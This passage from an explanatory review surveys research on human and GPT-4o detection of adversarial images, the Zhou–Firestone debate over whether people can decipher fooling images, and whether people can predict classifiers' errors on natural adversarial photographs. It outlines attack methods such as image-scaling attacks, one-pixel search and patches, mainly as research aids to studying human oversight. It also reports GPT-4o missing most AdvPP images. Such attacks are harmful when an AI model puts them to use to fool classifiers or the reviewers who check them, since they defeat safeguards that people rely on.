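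The subtler attacks also made people less sure about real photographs. These photographs came from the same collection in every experiment, but their average rating was 0.92 or higher in the experiments with the four more obvious attacks, 0.72 in the one with ACA and 0.59 in the one with AdvPP. Participants took about 23 minutes on average in the ACA and AdvPP experiments, compared with 18 or 19 in the others.

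### How GPT-4o did on the same images

The team also tested whether a model could replace the human raters. They asked GPT-4o, an OpenAI model that accepts images, to rate all the real and altered images on the same scale, with instructions based on those given to people. The last column below shows the share of images that GPT-4o rated on the correct side of zero.

| Images | People's mean rating | GPT-4o's mean rating | GPT-4o correct |
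|---|---|---|---|
| Real | 0.87 | 1.81 | 95.8% |
| SemAdv | −1.06 | −0.91 | 89.1% |
| cAdv | −1.67 | −1.41 | 90.2% |
| NCF | −1.69 | −1.50 | 94.7% |
| DA | −1.39 | −1.51 | 88.7% |
| AdvPP | −0.52 | 0.50 | 29.5% |
| ACA | −1.16 | −0.63 | 61.4% |

GPT-4o caught only 29% of the AdvPP images and, on average, rated them closer to real than to modified. Fazlija and colleagues take this as a sign that even sophisticated models struggle to detect adversarial inputs. But GPT-4o also rarely raised a false alarm, and its ratings of real and altered images differed more than people's did for all six attacks (by 1.3 points versus 1.1 for AdvPP). Many of its misses may therefore come from a high threshold for calling an image modified. Someone using it as a filter could treat every rating below +2 as suspicious, which would catch more attacks but also raise more false alarms.

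The comparison slightly favors people, because they rated a hundred images in a row and could learn what a particular attack looked like, while GPT-4o saw each image on its own. Rating a full set of 2,966 images with GPT-4o cost about $5, and a study with people cost about $293.

The 29% is a poor guide to what machines can detect now, because the results date from around June 2025 and the team tested no model newer than GPT-4o, which was already a year old. Researchers are also building dedicated detectors on models that handle both images and text, as in *Detecting Adversarial Images through Response Profiles of Vision-Language Models* (2026).

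### Why automatic quality scores missed what people saw

Many researchers who publish unrestricted attacks rely on automatic measures of image quality instead of asking people. Some of these measures use a neural network to turn each image into a list of numbers, then calculate how far the whole collection of altered images lies from the real one. Fazlija and colleagues combined eight measures, most of them of this kind, into one ranking of six attacks. NCF came first, although people found it the most obvious of the six, and AdvPP and ACA came last.

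AdvPP may have scored worse partly because fewer of its images were scored. The Fréchet distance, the best known of these scores, tends to be worse for small collections, and AdvPP fooled the model on 241 photographs, compared with about 2,700 for NCF. AdvPP would therefore probably have had a worse score even if its images had been just as realistic.

Other measures compare each altered image with its original. The team tested 15 of them. The most consistent, TOPIQ, had a correlation with people's ratings of 0.46 for SemAdv, only 0.10 for AdvPP, and slightly below zero for cAdv. Noise in the human ratings explains some of the weak correlations, since the NCF images in that analysis averaged fewer than two ratings each. But the AdvPP images averaged about ten, and the measures still did badly on them.

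A more basic problem is that these measures compare an image with its original, which the viewers may never have seen. Without it, they could judge only whether the image looked odd. A slightly smeared eye looks odd, while a red door repainted blue looks natural even though the image has changed much more.

### Changes that specialists missed

A much smaller study found that people can miss almost all alterations. Dutta and Zhang (2025), in *IAP*, recruited 28 people with a background in machine learning, most of whom already knew about adversarial inputs. Each saw 20 pairs of pictures, an original beside a copy with an adversarial patch, and was asked whether the left picture, the right one, both or neither looked adversarial. They picked out the altered picture in 94.5% of pairs when the patches came from an existing method, but in only 4.2%, or about 12 of 280 answers, when they came from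 Dutta and Zhang's own method.

The 94.5% shows that the participants understood the task and were trying. The 4.2% is harder to interpret, because no pair consisted of two clean pictures and the paper gives no false alarm rate. Even those 12 answers could have been guesses. But people with only a faint suspicion could answer "both look clean", so the test may have missed the kind of slight sensitivity that Veerabadran and colleagues found with forced choice.

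In *Adversarial attacks hidden in plain sight*, Göpfert, Artelt and colleagues (2019) showed 35 people pairs of pictures for five seconds and asked whether the two were identical. Some pairs were identical, to control for false alarms, and participants almost always recognised these. Participants noticed the changes from a standard attack in more than half of the pairs, but in fewer than half when the attack concentrated its changes in visually busy parts of the picture.

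In the study by Göpfert and colleagues, people shown this second kind of image beside its original called the two identical significantly less often than they did pairs that really were identical. The attack made the changes harder to see, but people still sometimes noticed them, which contradicts the paper's conclusion that people do not perceive these images as different from the originals.

The near-invisible patches in *IAP* are consistent with the SCOOTER results because the two studies attacked different kinds of classifier. Dutta and Zhang attacked ordinary classifiers, which their patches fooled more than 99% of the time on ImageNet photographs. The attacks in SCOOTER had to fool a classifier hardened against small changes. The SCOOTER team suspects that this is one reason the NCF and cAdv images looked cruder than the samples in the original papers. The original researchers may also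 have picked their best samples. The SCOOTER ratings therefore probably overstate how visible the same attacks would be against an unprotected model.

### When nobody says to look

People in all these image studies knew they were looking for alterations. Fazlija and colleagues advertised theirs under the title "How good are you at detecting modified images?" and offered participants a place on a leaderboard. The instructions explained the typical signs, such as unnatural colours and unusually sharp edges. To take part, people generally had to find the altered picture in at least five of six practice pairs, and 117 failed. Half of the images in the main task were altered, so participants had more reason to trust any one suspicion than a reviewer who rarely sees an attack.

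The real photographs were also unusually clean. The team had removed or cropped pictures with watermarks, filters, coloured borders and other visible edits. It also told participants to count a social-media filter or greyscale conversion as a modification. A reviewer who applied that rule to ordinary uploads would flag many pictures edited only to look nicer, so someone who is good at spotting edits may still be poor at identifying attacks.

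In *Image Scaling Attack Simulation*, Kelly, Flanery and Chamon (2024) tested whether people notice tampering without being warned about it. Their attack exploits the way software shrinks photographs before a classifier processes them. The attacker changes scattered pixels so that a photograph of a dog becomes a photograph of a cat when shrunk. At full size, a person still sees a dog, with faint dots across the image.

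In one study, 78 people with computing experience, nearly all of them students, had to work out why a colleague's cat-and-dog classifier performed badly. They could inspect a selection of its training pictures, all of which the researchers had altered, deliberately exaggerating the traces. Most participants suspected that the pictures were the problem, but only two wrote that someone had tampered with them, and five more mentioned noise. Others blamed a biased sample or wrote that "the dogs had too many cat features", which suggests that some of them had noticed something odd but attributed it to an innocent cause. After the researchers revealed the attack, 49% said they had considered the possibility of one.

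The participants, who now knew what to look for, then took a quiz with seven new pictures, three of them altered. On average, they marked 57.3% of the altered pictures, but also 37.1% of the clean ones. With equal numbers of altered and clean pictures, those rates would give 60% correct answers, compared with 50% for guessing. People who had just learned about this type of attack caught more of the altered pictures than those who already knew about it, but also marked more of the clean ones.

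## Can people tell what a machine will see in an image made to fool it?

A person may notice something odd about a picture and distrust the machine's answer without being able to predict it. Prediction seems hardest for fooling images, which Nguyen and colleagues wrote could be "totally unrecognizable to human eyes", though they did not test this on people. *Humans can decipher adversarial images* (Zhou and Firestone, 2019) tested it and reported that people can anticipate the machine's answers. This result drew a detailed rebuttal, and much of the dispute is about how to measure agreement between people and machines.

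### Eight guessing experiments

Zhou and Firestone recruited 1,800 people through Mechanical Turk. They excluded those who didn't finish or clicked through too quickly, which left about 1,600. The instructions described a machine that names what is in a picture and sometimes "gives surprising answers". Participants saw only pictures that had produced such answers, and in seven of the eight experiments they had to guess the machine's answer.

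Experiment 1 used 48 patterned images from Nguyen and colleagues, which AlexNet had assigned to classes such as "pinwheel" and "bagel". Each image appeared with two labels, AlexNet's own and one taken at random from the other 47 images. People chose AlexNet's label 74% of the time, against 50% by chance, and 98% of participants chose it more often than chance. They tended to prefer the random label for only three images.

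People might prefer "bagel" to a random label such as "pinwheel" for an orange-yellow blob simply because bagels are that colour. Experiment 2 therefore replaced the random label with AlexNet's second choice, which for the bagel image was "pretzel". This time 91% of people beat chance, but the share of images on which people tended to choose AlexNet's first choice fell from 94% to 71%. Experiment 3a showed all 48 labels at once. Experiment 3b did the same but asked "What is this?" without mentioning the machine in the instructions.

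The other four experiments covered different attacks:

- In Experiment 4, people saw eight squares of coloured static and a label such as "robin", with five photographs of robins, and picked the square that matched.
- Experiment 5 used 100 of the altered digits that Papernot and colleagues had made. People had to say which digit the machine had seen, and could not choose the original one.
- Experiment 6 used 22 photographs with a small adversarial patch in one corner, which made a classifier take a subway train for a milk can, for example.
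- Experiment 7 showed computer-drawn objects from three angles. Their surface texture made a classifier take an orange, say, for a power drill.

In each of these experiments, more than 80% of people beat chance. Zhou and Firestone concluded that human intuition is a better guide to machine errors than researchers had assumed. They suspected that people could interpret other attacks just as well, and noted that the sticker Brown and colleagues used to make a classifier label a banana a "toaster" looks quite like a toaster.

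Zhou and Firestone did not claim that people recognise fooling images in the ordinary way, and doubted that anyone could name the target class without some idea of the options. People can see that a cloud looks like a dog without believing that it is one. A classifier cannot express the difference between looking like a dog and being one, because it must always output one of its labels. Zhou and Firestone suggested that their participants, who also had to pick a label, were in the same position.

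### What the 98% counts

In *What do adversarial images tell us about human vision?*, Dujmović, Malhotra and Bowers (2020) reanalysed Zhou and Firestone's public data. They pointed out that figures such as 98% and 88% are the share of people who scored above chance, rather than the share of answers that matched the machine's. In Experiment 3a, someone choosing blindly among 48 labels for 48 images would match the machine once on average. Zhou and Firestone therefore counted everyone with two or more matches as above chance, along with half of those who had exactly one, so a person with two matches counted as much as a person with 48.

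To show what this measure does, Dujmović and colleagues calculated the score of a group of blindfolded people. Each guess has a 1 in 48 chance of matching, so the probability of exactly k matches is

C(48, k) × (1/48)^k × (47/48)^(48−k),

where C(48, k) is the number of ways to choose k images out of 48. This gives 36.4% for no matches and 37.2% for exactly one, which leaves 26.4% for two or more. Adding half of the people with one match gives 26.4% + 18.6%, or 45%.

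In the two experiments with 48 labels, 88% and 90% of participants matched the machine more often than chance would predict, so their agreement with it was not due to chance. But this measure gets close to 100% even when agreement is low. If every participant had a 10% chance of matching the machine on each image, the same formula would put 98% of them above chance. None of the 335 people in these two experiments matched the machine on even half of the images.

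Dujmović and colleagues preferred mean agreement, the average share of images on which a person gives the same answer as the machine. Zhou and Firestone had reported it only for Experiment 1. The table shows both measures.

| Experiment | Options | People above chance | Mean agreement | Chance level |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Machine's label or a random one | 98% | 74.2% | 50% |
| 2 | Machine's first or second choice | 91% | 61.6% | 50% |
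| 3a | 48 labels, guess the machine's answer | 88% | 10.1% | 2.1% |
| 3b | 48 labels, "What is this?" | 90% | 10.0% | 2.1% |
| 4 | Eight static images for one label | 81% | 29.0% | 12.5% |
| 5 | Nine digits | 89% | 16.0% | 11.1% |
| 6 | Patch in a photograph, machine's label or a random one | 87% | 73.5% | 50% |
| 7 | Textured object, machine's label or a random one | 83% | 59.6% | 50% |

Mean agreement between people and the machine is above chance in all eight experiments. With 48 labels to choose from, people agree with the machine at nearly five times the chance rate, but nine in ten of their answers still differ from the machine's.

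Agreement also varied widely between images. One image looks like a chain-link fence, and most people could see why AlexNet called it that. Another has rows of rectangles that suggest a computer keyboard. But on 21 of the 48 images, people agreed with the machine at or below the rate expected by chance. The machine's label was the most popular human choice for only 12 images in Experiment 3a and 10 in Experiment 3b. It was among the five most popular choices for 63% of the images in Experiment 3a, though, compared with about 10% by chance.

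The digit result is weaker than the 89% figure makes it look. *An Adversarial (re)Analysis of Zhou/Firestone 2019*, a blog post reanalyzing the same data, found that people answered "8" very often, whatever the machine had seen. Answering "8" often would by itself raise mean agreement only if 8 was also an unusually common target, so part of the five points above chance may be genuine.

In Zhou and Firestone's static experiment, agreement rose from about 23% on the first trial to about 35% on the eighth. They suggested that training might make people better at reading adversarial images. The post offers another explanation, which is that people could rule out squares they had already used, because the same eight were available throughout. Elimination can't explain the 23% on the first trial, which is nearly twice the chance level.

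### When every label fits the picture

If people in these experiments were making educated guesses from colour and outline, they should do much worse when the wrong labels also fit the picture. Dujmović and colleagues tested this in the first of five new experiments, each with about 200 people. They offered four labels for each of ten of the 48 fooling images. One image shows a bright orange curve, which AlexNet classifies as "volcano". Half the participants chose between "volcano" and three random labels. The other half chose between "volcano", "lighter", "missile" and "table lamp", all of which can involve an orange curve.

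People agreed with the machine 49.8% of the time with random labels but 28.5% of the time with competing labels, slightly above the 25% expected by chance. AlexNet was over 99% confident in its answer with all 1,000 ImageNet classes available, including the competing ones.

The same weak knowledge of the images could produce all of these results. Suppose people learned nothing from half of the images, but could rule out nine in ten wrong labels for each of the others, perhaps because the answer had to be something round and golden. With one random alternative, they would be right 95% of the time on the informative images and 50% on the rest, or about 73% overall. With 48 labels, four or five wrong ones would typically remain on an informative image, and overall agreement would be about 11%. If the experimenter chose only wrong labels for things that were also round and golden, agreement would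 fall to chance. These figures are close to the observed 74%, 10% and 28.5%.

In the second new experiment, the researchers changed the images instead of the labels. Nguyen and colleagues had produced several images for each class that AlexNet classified with equal confidence. A separate group of 100 people picked the image that looked most like each class and the one that looked least like it. New participants then labelled one set or the other, choosing between AlexNet's label and random alternatives. Agreement with AlexNet was far above chance for the best images and significantly below chance for the worst. People therefore do not recognise a penguin, for example, by the same features as AlexNet. They choose AlexNet's label when an image happens to contain something they also associate with penguins.

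The third experiment added fooling images made for a classifier of handwritten digits. People chose from ten options, so they would agree with the classifier 10% of the time by chance. They agreed about 26% of the time on images made for ImageNet classifiers, 13.5% on patterned digit images, and 10.4% on digit images made of static. The 13.5% is partly due to people choosing 0 and 1 more often than other digits.

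Dujmović, Malhotra and Bowers (2019), in *Humans cannot decipher adversarial images*, had already reported some of these results. In that version, participants also rated their confidence, which was far below the classifier's 99.6%. Agreement on individual patterned images ranged from 5% to 59%, so doing well on one image did not mean someone would do well on the next.

The people in these new experiments had to say what the image showed, whereas most of Zhou and Firestone's participants had to guess what a machine had answered. Strictly speaking, the new experiments measure labelling rather than prediction. The difference probably matters little for fooling images, since the two instructions produced almost identical agreement in Experiments 3a and 3b. People asked to "think like a machine" seem to ask themselves what the picture looks like. That would explain why they do worse on the altered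 digits, where they know that the digit they see is the wrong answer.

### The argument in peer review

*eLife* published *What do adversarial images tell us about human vision?* along with the reviewers' comments and the replies. Firestone was one of the three reviewers. The longest set of comments is evidently his, because its writer uses "we" for the team that ran the 2019 study.

His main objection was that the critique had misstated the claim it attacked. He and Zhou had set out to refute the statement that fooling images are totally unrecognisable, and for that purpose, he argued, it makes sense to count people rather than average their results. He compared this to testing a diet that someone has called totally ineffective. If 95% of dieters lose weight, the diet has some effect, even if most lose only a pound. The average could mislead, because large losses by a few people might hide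 gains by the majority. He also reported that Nguyen had since written to him that "totally unrecognizable" might have been an overstatement.

Dujmović and colleagues replied that Nguyen's team had claimed only that such images are possible, and had noted that people can recognise some of them once they know the label. Dujmović's team also quoted stronger statements from the 2019 paper, including one about "surprisingly universal agreement with the machine's choices". A reader could take that phrase to mean that 98 people in 100 would give the machine's label for a given image.

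People beat chance on average in every one of Firestone's experiments, so his narrow claim is right. But the abstract of the 2019 paper suggests that human intuition may be "a surprisingly reliable guide" to machine errors, and neither measure supports that. With 48 options, people's intuition was right one time in ten, which is not reliable no matter how many people share it.

They also disagreed about what the 2019 paper had said about superficial features. Firestone wrote that he and Zhou had always thought people were making educated guesses. Dujmović and colleagues pointed to Experiment 2, from which the paper had concluded that people can appreciate "deeper features" that separate the machine's first choice from its second. They doubted that the second choice was a hard alternative, because AlexNet gave its first choice such high confidence that the second might hardly fit the picture.

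Firestone's criticism of the competing labels is stronger. Dujmović and colleagues chose labels that looked right to them, then found that other people, who see as they do, were drawn to those labels. Firestone called this close to "double-dipping". The researchers accepted the danger and said they did not claim that agreement would be near chance if people were shown all 1,000 labels. They considered the size of the drop the important finding. Firestone also objected that they had originally picked the best and worst images themselves. They reran that experiment with images chosen by a separate group and got the same pattern.

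He also thought it unfair to focus on the experiments with 48 labels, which he and Zhou had designed to be as hard as possible. People often answered within a few seconds, too quickly to have read the whole list, so 10% may understate what a patient person could do. The critics replied that a long list comes closest to the choice the classifier faces.

### Is the limit in the eye?

Zhou and Firestone did not expect people to read every adversarial image. They doubted that anyone could see a gibbon in the slightly perturbed panda, even when forced to choose. They stated their expectation as the "knowable noise" conjecture, which says that an attack will tend to produce images that people judge to resemble the target class if three conditions hold:

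1. The noise is visible to a physical sensor such as the eye.
2. The image is robust and transferable, meaning that it still works after changes such as rotation and also fools other systems.
3. The system under attack recognises a wide range of images as accurately as people do.

The first condition rests on an argument about visual acuity. A classifier receives exact pixel values, while a person views a screen and can't see very fine detail or very faint contrast. In many versions of the panda image, the perturbation is too small to change any pixel value that a monitor displays. We therefore can't learn anything about how people classify objects from their failure to see the gibbon, because the perturbation never reaches them. Firestone developed the general point in *Performance vs. competence in human–machine comparisons* (2020). *A comparative biology approach to DNN modeling of vision*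 summarises his position as saying that a fair comparison puts human limits on the machine, puts the machine's limits on people, and suits the task to each.

Dujmović and colleagues gave two reasons why acuity cannot be the main explanation. First, a single algorithm produced both the best and the worst penguin images, and it would be strange if AlexNet used visible features in the images that people can read and invisible ones in the images that they can't. Second, many attacks fool the machine with changes that people easily see but ignore, such as a new colour or an unusual pose.

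Firestone, as reviewer, accepted the first reply for the patterned images but not for static. The critics' fourth experiment, which he called the most interesting part of their paper, tested static. They started with random pixel values and changed them step by step, using a method based on the fast gradient sign method, until AlexNet or ResNet-18 assigned a chosen class over 99% confidence. People saw three of these images with five photographs of the class and had to choose the image that matched the photographs. They performed at chance (33%), and their accuracy was not significantly above chance for any single image.

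This was the clearest failure in either team's work, and limited visual acuity plausibly explains it. The older static images had evolved over many generations, and Zhou and Firestone noticed a small object near the centre of many of them. The new method starts with strong random noise and needs only small changes to make a network classify the image with high confidence. The difference between a "robin" and a "centipede" in these images is therefore probably a faint perturbation hidden under much stronger static. If so, the images fail the conjecture's first condition.

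Veerabadran and colleagues later found a two-point lean at ε = 2, which complicates the acuity argument because it means the eye does pick up something from perturbations about as faint as the panda's. Firestone cited Elsayed and colleagues in support of his position because their attack, which included a model of the retina, had influenced people. Dujmović and colleagues cited the same study in support of theirs because the effect was small in people compared with machines. Making the machine's visual input more like ours therefore seems to close some of the gap, though most of it remains.

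The critics' fifth experiment comes closer to testing the conjecture's second condition. They searched 10,000 patterned images for ones that at least nine of ten networks assigned to the same class with high confidence, and kept 20. People agreed with the networks well above chance when the wrong labels were random, but significantly below chance when the wrong labels fitted the picture. The researchers chose the fitting labels by asking 20 other people what they saw in each image, which makes the test more realistic but also harder to pass. They had also removed images that looked like the class, such as the chain-link fence, which lowers agreement further.

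Whether the fifth experiment counts against the conjecture depends on what "resemble" means. The images resembled their target classes more than they resembled a random class, but they resembled several other classes even more. The conjecture as stated does not specify which comparison to use, so both teams can claim that the result supports their view.

### Newer networks

All the networks in this dispute are old. AlexNet dates from 2012 and would not meet the conjecture's third condition, human-level accuracy on a wide range of images. Current models might meet it. *LAION-C* (2025) found that the best vision models matched or outperformed people on heavily distorted pictures, and noted that people had been far ahead only a few years earlier. *The Comparison of Human and Machine Performance in Object Recognition* (2026) found that recent models' responses also resemble people's more closely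 than older networks' do. If the conjecture is right, people should find it easier to tell what these newer models will see in images made to fool them.

Nobody seems to have repeated the guessing task with a current model, so this prediction remains untested. The necessary images are easy to make, at least for networks somewhat newer than AlexNet. In *SPOOF*, Gupta, Adami and Dolson (2025) remade the original fooling images for ResNet-50, a network from 2015, and ViT-B/16, from 2020, and both still classified them with high confidence. They also introduced a simpler attack, which starts with a black image and repeatedly gives one random pixel a random colour value, keeping each change only if it raises the network's confidence in the target class. After up to 50,000 attempts, less than 4% of the image had changed on average, and the typical confidence was 98% for ResNet-50 and 99.6% for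 ViT-B/16.

The resulting images look like scattered dots, and Gupta and colleagues call them unrecognisable. They did not test this on people, so they made the same assumption that had prompted Zhou and Firestone's study. ViT-B/16 was the most accurate of their networks on ordinary photographs, but it was also the easiest to fool in most of their tests. This suggests that better recognition does not make a machine's errors easier for people to interpret, unless people can see more in the dots than expected.

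The closest recent experiment is by Reznik and colleagues, who asked people to label images rather than guess a machine's answer. They used an image generator to search for pictures that two adversarially trained classifiers confidently labelled differently, such as "lion" and "container ship". Sixty people chose between the two labels for 1,008 such pictures. Each of the four classifiers agreed with them between 48.6% and 51.3% of the time on the pictures made to target it, which is close to chance. The pictures were not unreadable, since the majority answer of the other participants predicted a person's choice about 86% of the time.

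These scores average 50% because the two classifiers always gave opposite answers, so every human choice agreed with one and contradicted the other. But the design did not force the scores to be so even. A classifier that classified the pictures as people do could have scored about 86%, lowering its rivals' scores, and none did. The researchers also tested 17 other robust classifiers that were not used to make the pictures. These agreed with individual people 67.3% of the time on average, while people agreed with one another 81.3% of the time.

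The two results show that a person's own impression is a fair guide to how a robust classifier will label strange pictures that weren't designed to fool it. But that impression is no better than chance when an attacker has searched for pictures on which that particular classifier disagrees with people, even if the person feels certain. Someone who had studied the classifier's habits might do better, but these participants had no reason to think about a machine.

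### A reviewer with no list

When people choose between the machine's label and a random alternative, their agreement with the machine shows whether the image contains any visible trace of the machine's class. When they choose from a long list, mean agreement shows how often people would pick that class from the options given. Competing labels show whether the trace points to one class or only rules out some others. A reviewer with no list of options needs a trace strong enough to bring the machine's class to mind, and none of these experiments measured whether the images contain one.

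We can roughly estimate how hard that is from the imagined people who could rule out nine labels in ten on half of the images. If they had to consider all 1,000 ImageNet classes, about 100 wrong labels would remain even on an informative image, and they would give the machine's answer well under 1% of the time. Real people would do better on the few images that look like their class, such as the chain-link fence, and on patches that contain a miniature picture of the target. Zhou and Firestone and the blog post both mention such patches in Experiment 6.

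Open-ended questions can also underestimate what people perceive. Lepori and Firestone (2022), in *Can You Hear Me Now?*, argue that much of this perception is latent or can't be explicitly reported, so comparisons can misjudge how much people and machines have in common. However, someone guarding a classifier can act only on what they can report.

Zhou and Firestone replied that real situations often narrow the machine's possible answers to a short list. For example, someone who sees odd marks on a speed limit sign knows that the machine will probably read it as a different speed limit. But their closest test of this was the digit experiment, where people chose from nine options and picked the machine's answer 16% of the time.

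Their instructions also told participants that every picture had caused a surprising answer, an advantage that a reviewer would lack. The experiments therefore measured only whether people could guess which error the machine had made. A reviewer who correctly expects an error can overrule the machine without knowing whether it labeled the picture a bagel or a pretzel. To test whether people can predict errors, researchers would have to mix in pictures that the machine gets right and count the false alarms, as a few have done with ordinary photographs.

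## Can people predict which ordinary photographs a machine will get wrong?

People can tell, well above chance, which of two photographs a classifier is more likely to get wrong. But when they have to predict its answer to a single photograph, they mostly assume it will give the same answer they would. Natural adversarial examples are a good test of prediction because they contain no signs of tampering that could reveal the error.

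### Photographs chosen because a classifier failed

Hendrycks and colleagues made a collection of natural adversarial examples called ImageNet-A. It covers 200 of the 1,000 ImageNet classes, which they chose because confusing them would be embarrassing, as with a Persian cat and a candle. The team downloaded photographs that users of sites such as iNaturalist and Flickr had tagged, then ran two versions of the classifier ResNet-50 on ten crops of each. They discarded a photograph if either version got any crop right or gave the correct class more than 15% confidence. They also kept at most 15 examples of any one confusion, because some, such as Persian cat and lynx, came up far too often. That left 1,452 dragonfly photographs for the final selection by hand.

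The last step matters because the filter keeps every photograph on which the tag and the classifier disagree, including those where the tag is wrong. If 2% of the 81,413 dragonfly tags had been wrong, nearly all of those pictures, about 1,600, would have passed the first filter and made up almost a fifth of the 8,925 that remained.

A low score on ImageNet-A partly reflects how much a model has in common with ResNet-50. A newly trained ResNet-50 scored 2.2%, although ordinary classifiers get about 90% on standard ImageNet photographs of the same classes. Adversarial training lowered the score to 1.7%. Training on ten times as many photographs raised it to 11.4%, and DeiT-base, a self-attention network, reached 28.2%.

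These scores are several years old. Sivakumar, Ferraro and Gokhale (2026) report an average of 27.1% on ImageNet-A in *Stress-Testing Visual Recognition and Reasoning in the Goldilocks Zone*, but for mostly older networks, none with more than 304 million parameters. The strongest models of 2026 are much larger and probably score far higher.

### Which of two photographs will fail?

In *When will AI misclassify?*, Nartker, Zhou and Firestone (2023) used natural adversarial examples to test whether people without special training can predict a machine's errors. For example, the machine labeled a photograph of a bird casting a shadow as a sundial and one of a straw beach umbrella as a broom.

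In the first four of their five experiments, people chose between two options. In Experiment 1, they accurately predicted which photographs machines would misclassify. They might have done this by picking whichever photograph looked less typical of its class, so in Experiments 2 to 4 they had to predict how the machine would misclassify a photograph. They could do this too, which takes more than noticing that a photograph looks unusual. For example, noticing that a bird looks strange isn't enough to predict that a machine will label it a sundial. In Experiment 5, the photographs appeared one at a time in a continuous stream, as they might for someone monitoring a real system, and people could still anticipate the errors.

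In *Trivial or impossible*, Meding, Schulze Buschoff and colleagues (2021) ran eleven very different classifiers on ImageNet's test photographs. At most one classifier was wrong on 46% of the photographs, and at most one was right on 11.5%. The team then showed people pairs of photographs, one easy and one hard, and asked which would be easier for a neural network. People chose correctly 81.4% of the time, against 50% by chance, and individual scores ranged from 72% to 89%. They also tended to agree about which photographs were hard.

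The team left out the remaining 42.5% of photographs, on which the classifiers disagreed. These are presumably harder to judge, and they matter most to someone interested in one particular classifier.

Judging one photograph is also harder than comparing two. In the standard model, each photograph gives the viewer a noisy impression of how difficult it is, and a comparison combines two impressions. On that model, 81.4% correct with pairs corresponds to about 74% correct with single photographs, if the viewer misses errors and wrongly flags correct answers at the same rate. If someone this accurate checked 1,000 photographs, of which the classifier got 100 wrong, they would flag about 74 of the errors and about 240 of the 900 correct answers, so about three in four of their warnings would be false alarms.

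### People expect the machine to agree with them

In *Explainable AI for Natural Adversarial Images*, Folke, Li and colleagues (2021) investigated whether explaining a classifier's decisions could overcome people's tendency to assume that it decides as they do. A team that included some of the same researchers had found this tendency earlier. It is a particular problem with adversarial inputs, because a person who easily recognises the object has no reason to expect an error.

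They recruited 160 people and showed each of them 89 photographs from 30 classes. ResNet-50 had classified about a third of the photographs correctly. Of the photographs it got wrong, half were standard ImageNet photographs and half were from ImageNet-A. For each photograph, people had to predict which of two labels ResNet-50 had chosen. When it was right, the labels were the true class and the class it most often confused with the true one. When it was wrong, the labels were the true class and its wrong answer, so people could predict the error only by choosing a label they could see was false.

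A quarter of the participants had no help. Another quarter saw saliency maps, which mark the regions of a picture that drove the classifier's decision. The third group saw four example photographs, two from each of the two possible classes, and the last group had both aids. The table, converted from the paper's regression coefficients, shows how often a typical participant would correctly predict the classifier's answer. Chance is 50% throughout.

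| Aid | ImageNet-A, classifier wrong | Standard photograph, classifier wrong | Standard photograph, classifier right |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 26% | 27% | 97% |
| Saliency maps | 49% | 44% | 95% |
| Examples | 35% | 32% | 88% |
| Both | 47% | 39% | 88% |

Without help, people predicted about a quarter of the classifier's errors, far fewer than if they had tossed a coin. They usually chose the true class, which explains both this low score and their almost perfect score when the classifier was right.

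This is compatible with the 81% that Meding and colleagues found. In their pairs, one photograph was always hard for the machine, so people only had to compare the two. Folke and colleagues asked people to decide whether a photograph was hard enough for the classifier to miss something they could plainly see. People may therefore have a fair sense of which photographs are harder for machines and still greatly underestimate how often machines fail on them.

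Nartker and colleagues' success with single photographs suggests that people can overcome this, perhaps when the task makes them think about errors. A reviewer who seldom sees an error is probably more like the participants who had no help.

### Do explanations help?

Saliency maps nearly doubled the share of ImageNet-A errors that people predicted, but only to chance level. They helped less with errors on standard photographs. Folke and colleagues suggest that the maps reveal when a classifier relies on strange features, which it tends to do on natural adversarial examples like those in ImageNet-A. For instance, if a classifier mislabels an accordion as a breastplate, a map that highlights the player's chest instead of the instrument would warn people of the error.

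That difference between the two kinds of error may not be robust. *A Psychological Theory of Explainability* (2022) used a version of the same 89-photograph task but treated all the errors as one kind, because its pilot work had found no clear distinction between the two.

Examples helped less than maps. The paper puts the benefit of maps at about four times that of examples, but its coefficients imply only a little more than twice. Examples may have helped less partly because of how the researchers chose them. A program tried random sets of four photographs until it found one that would lead a simulated learner to give the classifier's answer with more than 80% probability. The researchers built that learner from ResNet-50 itself, so the examples worked on a model related to the classifier but would not necessarily work on a person.

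People who had both aids did slightly worse on the machine's errors than people who had only the maps. The study doesn't establish why. Both aids may give the same warning, so someone already suspicious from the map would learn little from the examples. People may also have had too much to look at, since the researchers made saliency maps for the examples too.

All the aids made people worse at predicting the classifier's answer when it was right. This matters more in practice than in the table, because the classifier was wrong on about two thirds of the study's photographs. If it were wrong on only one in ten, people would predict its answer about 90% of the time with maps or without help, because the small loss on the many correct answers would cancel the large gain on the few errors. With examples alone, they would predict it about 83% of the time. Maps could still be useful where missing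 an error does much more harm than a false alarm.

Other studies of saliency maps have had mixed results. *How explainable AI affects human performance* (2024), a systematic review, found that in tasks about understanding the AI, maps were mostly more helpful when the AI was wrong. They did not help when the AI had identified a different object or used only part of the right one. The review also cites a study in which maps led people to accept wrong predictions. In *Evaluating Saliency Map Explanations for Convolutional Neural Networks* (2020), participants were right on only 46.9% of a network's false positives and 36.7% of its false negatives. Both figures are below chance, as in the study by Folke and colleagues.

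### Practice with one classifier

A person who works with the same classifier every day might learn to predict its answers. Glasgow, Kopecky and colleagues (2022), in *Won't You See My Neighbor?*, tested this with a classifier that decided whether a photograph had to do with baseball. Most of the photographs unrelated to baseball showed other sports. For each of 60 photographs, shown in three blocks of 20, the 149 participants said whether they thought it was about baseball, predicted the classifier's answer, and then learned the classifier's answer.

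In the second and third blocks, about half of the participants also saw the four photographs closest to the target on a map of the classifier's internal features. These neighbours show what the classifier treats as similar to the target. If the four photographs closest to a lacrosse match all show baseball games, the classifier may well label the match as baseball.

The classifier was right on 14 of the 20 photographs in every block, so someone who always expected it to be right would score 14. The table shows the average number of correct predictions.

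| Participants | Block 1 | Block 2 | Block 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Target photograph only | 12.0 | 13.4 | 12.8 |
| Neighbours shown from Block 2 | 12.3 | 13.9 | 14.3 |

Even after 40 photographs with feedback, people without the neighbours never averaged 14, the score they would have got by trusting the classifier every time. They may still have had some insight into its errors. Someone who correctly predicts three of the six errors, but also expects errors on four of the 14 correct answers, scores 13. Someone who expected the same number of errors but picked the photographs at random would average about 11.

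The neighbours helped, but the group that saw them scored only 0.3 above that simple strategy. Participants in this group did better when more of the neighbours matched the classifier's answer, so they seem to have relied heavily on the neighbours. The researchers had deliberately chosen many photographs whose neighbours came from the other class.

Seeing the neighbours also made people worse at labelling. Participants who saw only the target got about 98% of the photographs right in every block, while those who saw neighbours fell from 98.9% to 92.4% and then rose slightly to 93.4%. This is a serious drawback for a safeguard, even though the neighbours helped people understand the machine's errors.

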